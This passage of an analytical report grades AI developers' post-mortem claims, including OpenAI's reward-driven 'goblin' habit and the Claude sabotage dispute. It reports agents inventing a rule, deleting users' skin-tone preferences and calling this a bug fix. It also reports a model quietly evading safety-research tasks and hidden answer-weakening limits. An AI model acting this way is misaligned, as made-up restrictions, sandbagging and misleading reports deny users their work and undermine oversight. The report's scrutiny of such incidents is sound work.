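OpenAI's own figures provide that evidence, but some are stronger than others. Based on the published shares, answers in the Nerdy style contained on average about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as answers without it. The Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to use language playfully, could explain that difference on its own. The audit of training data is more relevant because it examined the reward directly. It found that the reward tended to favour creature words in 76.2% of datasets, but OpenAI didn't say how many datasets there were or how strong the preference was. If there were 21, the reward favoured creature words in 16 of them, and chance alone would produce 16 or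 more about once in 75 tries. If there were 210, chance would be extremely unlikely to produce such a high percentage.

OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. They rose again with GPT‑5.5, which never launched with that personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT‑5.5 had learned to imitate. If an earlier model rewarded for mentioning goblins wrote some of those examples, GPT‑5.5 could have picked up the habit without any Nerdy instructions. This fits the rise, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the reused examples.

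OpenAI made one part of its account easy to check by publishing a command that starts Codex without the lines of its instructions that mention goblins. Anyone can give GPT‑5.5 the same tasks with and without those lines and count how often it mentions creatures. This would show how well the instruction hides the habit, but not where the habit came from. For later models, OpenAI says it has removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Outsiders can count goblins in those models too, but because OpenAI made both changes at once, they couldn't tell which one caused a drop.

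### Why explanations about servers stay untested

Microsoft's account of Bing held up in much the same way as the better-known ones. Long chats were part of the problem, and the statements that later evidence contradicted were about what Microsoft had tested and what it had heard from users. The other cases differ mainly in that people have found little evidence about them. Gemini's historical images caused a political row, which gave Google's employees a reason to talk to reporters, but few people would risk their jobs to reveal the truth about a faulty kernel. A chatbot producing gibberish for one night is also unlikely to lead to a lawsuit large enough to bring out internal records. These accounts are rated "untested" partly because few people were interested in checking them, and the rating is little guide to whether they would have survived a proper search.

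Post-mortems of infrastructure faults are also hard to check because the repair destroys the evidence. Researchers can rerun an old system prompt if somebody saved it, and can test a model for as long as the developer offers it, but they can't rebuild OpenAI's servers as they were on one evening in February 2024. ChatGPT's users had only screenshots of that fault, whereas the 2026 changes to Claude Code lasted for weeks and left traces in logs on a software developer's computer.

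A developer that blames a faulty kernel can make the claim testable without opening its data centres, by publishing the kernel, naming the chip, and giving an input for which the kernel returns the wrong number. Anthropic came fairly close to this with its compiler fault in 2025, partly because the compiler was public. OpenAI did nothing similar for the gibberish its model produced in 2024, and its explanation is no easier to check now than it was then.

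### Verdicts

| Case | Developer's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Hostile answers came in chats of 15 or more questions | The Associated Press met defensive answers after a handful | Qualified |
| Bing, 2023 | Long chats and copied tone caused them | The worst insults came in a long chat, but OpenAI had reportedly warned that the model needed more training | Qualified |
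| Bing, 2023 | There were "literally a handful" of examples | Nobody outside Microsoft has a count | Untested |
| Bing, 2023 | Earlier trials brought "literally zero negative feedback of this type" | Gupta complained on Microsoft's forum in November 2022 | Contradicted |
| Bing, 2024 | The Indian tests used no OpenAI model | Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed using GPT‑4 | Contradicted |
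| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Faulty kernels on some GPU configurations caused the gibberish | OpenAI published no code or measurements | Untested |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | A separate bug caused the empty replies | Only OpenAI has the records | Untested |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | People had shared a very large number of faked screenshots | Nobody outside Google has a count | Untested |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | They generally don't make things up | Oumi tested only later versions | Untested |
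| AI Overviews, later document | They are designed to show information that good web results support | Oumi found unsupported facts in about half of them | Qualified |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | They are about as accurate as featured snippets | Oumi did not compare them with ordinary results | Untested |
| Goblins, 2026 | The habit extended to several other creatures | The Codex instruction listed the same six before OpenAI explained it | Confirmed |
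| Goblins, 2026 | A reward for the Nerdy style caused it | Only OpenAI can examine the reward | Untested |
| Goblins, 2026 | Removing the reward and filtering the data will make the habit less likely | Nobody seems to have published counts for later models | Untested |

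## Counting the verdicts and judging the next post-mortem

The seven verdict tables contain 87 claims about 19 incidents, and one of the verdicts is already out of date. Meta blamed its break-in on a testing partner's misconfiguration, a claim outsiders could not check. In November 2026 Dan Lahav, who runs the Israeli company Irregular Security, accepted the blame and said his firm had not set up the isolation as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Bloomberg also reported that Irregular oversaw tests behind incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta's claim therefore moves from untested to confirmed, but the confirmation is weak because Irregular works for AI developers and Lahav has given few technical details.

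### The combined table

C stands for confirmed, Q for qualified, X for contradicted and U for untested. Some claims could go in more than one column. Statements about what a company told its users count as scope claims. OpenAI's statement that it had no launch test for sycophancy counts as a claim about prior knowledge, because the company could have learned of the problem from such a test.

| Incident | Scope | Mechanism | Decision | Prior knowledge | Repair |
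|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile answers, 2023 | 1 Q, 1 U | 1 Q | – | 2 X | – |
| Gemini's historical images, 2024 | 2 C | 1 Q, 1 U | 1 C, 2 Q, 1 U | – | 1 U |
| ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024 | – | 1 U | – | – | – |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | 2 U | 1 U | 1 Q | – | – |
| ChatGPT's empty replies, June 2024 | – | 1 U | – | – | – |
| Grok's instruction to ignore sources, February 2025 | – | 1 C | 1 U | – | – |
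| GPT‑4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | 2 C, 1 X | 1 U | 2 Q | 1 C, 2 Q | 1 Q, 1 U |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | – | 1 C, 1 U | 1 U | – | 1 Q, 1 X |
| Grok as "MechaHitler", July 2025 | – | 2 Q, 1 U | – | – | 1 Q |
| Grok 4 and Musk's opinions, July 2025 | – | – | – | – | 1 C |
| Claude's infrastructure bugs, 2025 | 1 C, 2 Q, 1 X, 1 U | 1 Q, 2 U | 1 U | – | 1 Q, 1 U |
| Grok's praise for Musk, November 2025 | – | 1 Q | – | – | – |
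| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | 1 X | – | – | – | 1 Q |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | 1 C, 1 Q, 1 U | 1 C, 2 Q, 1 X, 2 U | 1 Q, 1 U | – | 3 X, 1 U |
| OpenAI's goblins, 2026 | 1 C | 1 U | – | – | 1 U |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | 1 C, 1 Q, 1 X | 2 Q | 1 Q | 1 U | 1 U |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 1 C, 1 Q | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's break-ins, 2026 | 1 Q | – | – | – | – |
| Meta's break-in, 2026 | – | 1 C | – | – | – |

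The totals give two confirmation rates. The lower one is the share of all claims that later evidence fully supported, and the higher one is the same share with untested claims left out.

| Type of claim | C | Q | X | U | Confirmed, out of all claims | Confirmed, out of tested claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 36% | 45% |
| Mechanism | 4 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 15% | 27% |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 8% | 13% |
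| Prior knowledge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 17% | 20% |
| Repair | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| All | 16 | 31 | 11 | 29 | 18% | 28% |

### Whether technical explanations hold up best

Claims about a technical cause might hold up better than claims about intentions, earlier warnings and repairs, because engineers can often establish the cause and a company usually has less reason to distort it.

The totals support this only weakly. Outside evidence confirmed four of the 15 tested mechanism claims (27%) and contradicted one (7%). It confirmed three of 23 decision, prior-knowledge and repair claims (13%) and contradicted six (26%). If both groups had the same underlying rate of contradiction, there would still be about a 14% chance that mechanism claims received at most one of the seven contradictions.

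Pooling the claims also obscures a large difference between those about decisions and the rest. Evidence contradicted four of the ten tested repair claims and two of the five tested claims about prior knowledge, but none of the eight about decisions. On contradictions alone, companies' claims about their own intentions held up better than their claims about technical causes.

That is partly because decision claims are hard to contradict. Doing so usually takes an internal document, and hardly any have become public. Companies also word these claims narrowly, as Anthropic did when it denied degrading its "models".

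Most of the tested claims about mechanism were partly right. In ten of the 15 cases, the company had identified a real factor but overstated how much it explained, or had left out part of the cause. For example, xAI's July update probably made Grok much worse, but Grok had started repeating antisemitic ideas before the update. A reader who trusts a technical explanation completely will therefore be wrong more often than one who treats it as part of the answer.

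Another 12 mechanism claims are untested. The share of mechanism claims that are fully accurate could therefore be anywhere from 15% (4 of 27), if none of the 12 are, to 59% (16 of 27), if all of them are. Grading the other 15 more carefully would not narrow that range.

### How little a small sample settles

Even without that problem, the numbers are too small to rank the types of claim with any confidence. Suppose that evidence confirms seven claims out of ten. The obvious estimate of the underlying rate is 70%, but ten claims could easily give seven confirmations when the true rate is quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

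(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of claims, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the interval is about 64% plus or minus 25 percentage points, or 40% to 89%. Seven out of ten is therefore compatible with a company whose claims fail more often than they hold, and with one whose claims hold almost nine times in ten.

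For tested claims in the combined table, the intervals are:

| Type of claim | Confirmed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% |
| Mechanism | 4 of 15 | 11% to 52% |
| Decision | 1 of 8 | 2% to 47% |
| Prior knowledge | 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |
| Repair | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

All five intervals overlap. None of the eight decision claims was contradicted, but that isn't conclusive either, since the interval for the contradicted share runs from 0% to 32%.

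### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but they aren't. Anthropic made 27 of them and OpenAI 26, so two companies account for 61% of the total. Three of the four contradicted repair claims come from one Anthropic report on Claude Code, and two of those were contradicted by the same fact, that Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back at a later date. Without the Claude Code incident, evidence contradicted only one repair claim in seven. Cases from different companies can also be linked, for example through Irregular, which had a role in tests for four developers.

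The interval also assumes that the claims are a fair sample, but people investigate the failures that anger or frighten them. Among the less famous post-mortems, eight of 14 claims are untested (57%), against 21 of 73 elsewhere (29%). Failures that nobody outside the developer noticed barely appear in the table. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 included models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI could describe these cases even if no user had seen them. If the table included them, it would probably have many more untested claims.

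Leaks are also more likely to reveal embarrassing facts. An employee who saw a company ignore a warning has a reason to call a reporter, while one who saw it handle a warning well usually doesn't. This makes claims about decisions and prior knowledge look worse than they are.

Ranking companies by their number of contradicted claims would reward the least informative, because publishing detail gives critics more to refute. Evidence contradicted five of Anthropic's claims, two each from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, and none of Google's. But Anthropic published dates and version numbers that anyone could compare with its release notes, while OpenAI's seven sentences about ChatGPT's gibberish included no such details. Long reports can also omit important details. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report quoted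 essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning.

The count also leaves out claims that companies only implied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The table has no row for this because an implication has no exact wording to grade, and leaving out such claims biases the count in the companies' favour.

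Outside evidence can also be wrong. During the complaints about Claude Code, the testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. TechDefused reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft then pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that results on comparable tasks had changed only modestly. A grader who relied on the headline figures would have marked Anthropic down because of a flawed comparison.

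Finally, graders may disagree on a verdict. OpenAI's claim that it "didn't proactively announce" the GPT‑4o update counts as contradicted because Sam Altman announced the update on X. Another grader could reasonably mark it as qualified, or leave it out as too trivial.

Two of the confirmed mechanism claims are especially open to dispute. The confirmation of Meta's claim relies on a contractor that works for the developers it tests. The confirmation of Boris Cherny's statement that hiding Claude's thinking text changed only the display relies on one user's estimates of how long that text was. Without these two, evidence confirmed two of 13 tested mechanism claims, or 15%, barely more than the 13% for decision, prior-knowledge and repair claims. Evidence still contradicted mechanism claims less often, at 8% against 26%. Since evidence has not often confirmed technical explanations, the main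 reason to believe them is that it has rarely contradicted them outright.

### What the word "accident" is worth

When a company calls a behaviour an accident, readers should usually become somewhat more confident that it was. By Bayes' rule, how much more depends on how often a company would say the same thing if it weren't true.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's misbehaviour was designed deliberately, counting effects the developer foresaw as deliberate. Suppose also that developers call misbehaviour an accident 95% of the time when it was one and 60% of the time when it was deliberate.

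Out of 1,000 such incidents, 700 would be accidents, and developers would call 665 of them accidents. The other 300 would be deliberate, and developers would call 180 of those accidents too. A reader who hears "accident" is therefore facing one of 845 cases, of which 180, or about 21%, are deliberate. In symbols:

P(design, given "accident") = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

The company's statement lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that the cause was deliberate only from 30% to 21%. The size of the drop depends mainly on how often developers falsely claim an accident. If they did so in only 10% of deliberate cases, 30 of the 695 cases they called accidents would be deliberate, and the probability would fall to about 4%.

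The record is some help in assessing the starting suspicion. In at least two of the 19 incidents (11%), the developer has acknowledged choosing an important part of the behaviour. Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort knowing that this would slightly reduce its intelligence. The share could be higher, since several decision claims are untested. It also depends on what counts as "the behaviour", because Google chose the range of people but says it didn't want the Nazi-era soldiers.

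The record is much less useful for estimating the rate of false denials. That would require a set of incidents known to be deliberate and a count of how many the developers called accidents. No decision claim in the table is contradicted, but a successful false denial would be listed there as untested. The 95% is a guess based on incentives, since a company has little reason to present an accident as a choice.

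The exact wording matters more than the average rate. A company risks little by saying "We did not intend this", even if its staff foresaw the problem. It would risk more by saying that nobody who approved the launch had seen any test showing the behaviour, because one email could disprove that. The 10% figure is more reasonable for this more specific denial.

### Questions for a new post-mortem

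1. How has the account changed since the first version? OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face left out the agents' earlier break-outs, which the company disclosed weeks later.
2. Did the trouble begin before the stated cause? Claude Code's performance in Ben Vanik's logs fell in February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic blamed.
3. Could an outsider reproduce the cause? OpenAI published nothing that would let anyone test its explanation of ChatGPT's gibberish.
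4. Does the denial cover effects that staff foresaw? Anthropic's denial that it degraded its models did not cover the lower default effort.
5. Who had noticed the problem earlier? A user in India complained about Bing's chatbot 11 weeks before Microsoft launched it.
6. Which users and products does the repair cover? Grok's public account stopped making as many sexualised images, while its chatbot kept producing them.

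### Trying the questions on the Claude sabotage dispute

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage AI research at every stage. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* also describes him as an Anthropic contractor. Other developers soon made similar accusations. Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks.

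Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, made the most detailed complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out his timeline. In October a Keeper engineer told Claude to test every preference members had listed about looks, including skin tone. One of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another added skin tone. Two days later, an agent deleted members' skin-tone preferences, and Claude reported the result as a bug fix. Kozloski says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences.

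Much of the suspicion comes from a document that Anthropic has since revised. The system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June described limits on the model's help with developing large AI models. These limits were "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026), so someone could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported on 11 June that the company had backed down. Flagged requests now bring a visible notice. In November, Freedom Bunker found both versions of the card online, but the original had no note saying that Anthropic had replaced it. Some critics were circulating the original as proof of what Claude does now.

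If Anthropic did withdraw the hidden limits on 10 June, they can't explain events at Keeper in October and November. Anthropic has acknowledged one other set of limits, on the later model Fable 5.2, which it announced at launch. According to a passage quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic held back skills during training that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. These limits don't explain the Keeper case either, because Keeper's code names Opus 5.5 as co-author and a matchmaking rule has nothing to do with designing language models.

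**Reproducing the cause.** Keeper's timeline fits overcaution quite well, since agents invented a rule and later agents enforced it. But overcaution doesn't explain why Claude drafted a message on 19 November telling Keeper's machine-learning lead that every preference was in. The online commentator Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer in October that "the fix drops those preferences". So Kozloski's word "silently" goes too far, though the lead could still have been misled.

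Readers have only the exhibits that Kozloski chose, with names removed, and a summary written by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Kozloski says he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, a prompt that invites a yes. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* adds that he offered to show independent researchers his evidence live, but had not released the logs behind a second accusation, that Claude had sabotaged Keeper's model for estimating IQ.

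The other complaints have similar weaknesses. The developer Astropulse found that an image model built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Arbus objected that the Neon session had started from Claude's work, so the comparison wasn't side by side. Some users got Claude to confess to sabotage, but Breunig rightly dismisses a model's apology as evidence. He suggests that newer agents take more initiative, which can look like sabotage to someone who gave vague instructions. That may explain some complaints, but Keeper's engineer had given a fairly clear instruction.

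Arbus's denial doesn't cover the limits that Anthropic deliberately trained into Fable 5.2 and announced, and it doesn't clearly cover a habit that training produced by accident. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra may have picked up such a habit. Inc. Russia reports that the model quietly avoided some requests for help with AI safety research when it should have refused openly. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research tasks, against 16% in tasks about measuring basic abilities. OpenAI suspected that training had accidentally rewarded quiet evasion, and it found a grading tool that scored evasion higher than open refusal. If something similar happened to Claude, users would receive worse work without being told, even though nobody had deliberately trained it to sabotage work.

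Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites Anthropic's own documents, which report that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Quitting like this could easily look like sabotage to a user, but the figure alone can't show whether the model quit because of the deliberate limits, a training accident or ordinary unreliability.

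According to Mint, Arbus said Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in several models, including Opus 5.5, but he didn't say when. If staff had recorded the problem before releasing Fable 5.2 and judged it acceptable, the overcaution would count as deliberate design, even though nobody wanted it. Test results from before the launch could settle this.

Anthropic offered a workaround but no fix. It told users they could ask Claude to review and remove its own rules, and said it was reducing overcaution in future models. Keeper's case suggests the workaround may be unreliable. The review agent said a human should decide, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway.

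Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked Anthropic for independent tests. A good test would give several models the same machine-learning tasks, along with ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty, in fresh sessions. Graders should not know which model did the work. If Claude fell behind only on machine learning, the complaints would be much more credible. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 would test Anthropic's claim that its limits are narrow, because the newer model should do better outside the limited areas.

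Such a test would be stronger evidence than the denial. Under the earlier assumptions, the denial reduces a 30% suspicion of deliberate design to 21%. Suppose the test would find no special weakness 90% of the time if there were no deliberate design, and 20% of the time if there were. A clean result would then reduce the suspicion from 21% to about 6%. The June episode showed that Anthropic was willing to weaken answers secretly, which justifies a higher starting suspicion. But Anthropic had described that policy in its own system card, which suggests that it might disclose another one.

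These verdicts are provisional, as of 30 November 2026, and are not part of the totals.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It has not trained Claude to sabotage work | No training records or fair outside tests are public | Untested |
| Overcaution explains some of the reports | Kozloski's timeline fits, but Claude also drafted a false assurance to Keeper's lead | Qualified |
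| It withdrew Fable 5's hidden limits on 10 June | Press reports relay the announcement; nobody seems to have published tests of the change | Untested |
| Fable 5.2's limits affect only narrow areas of AI research | Nobody seems to have published a comparison with Opus 5.5 | Untested |
| Users can get Claude to remove its own rules | Nobody seems to have tested this systematically | Untested |
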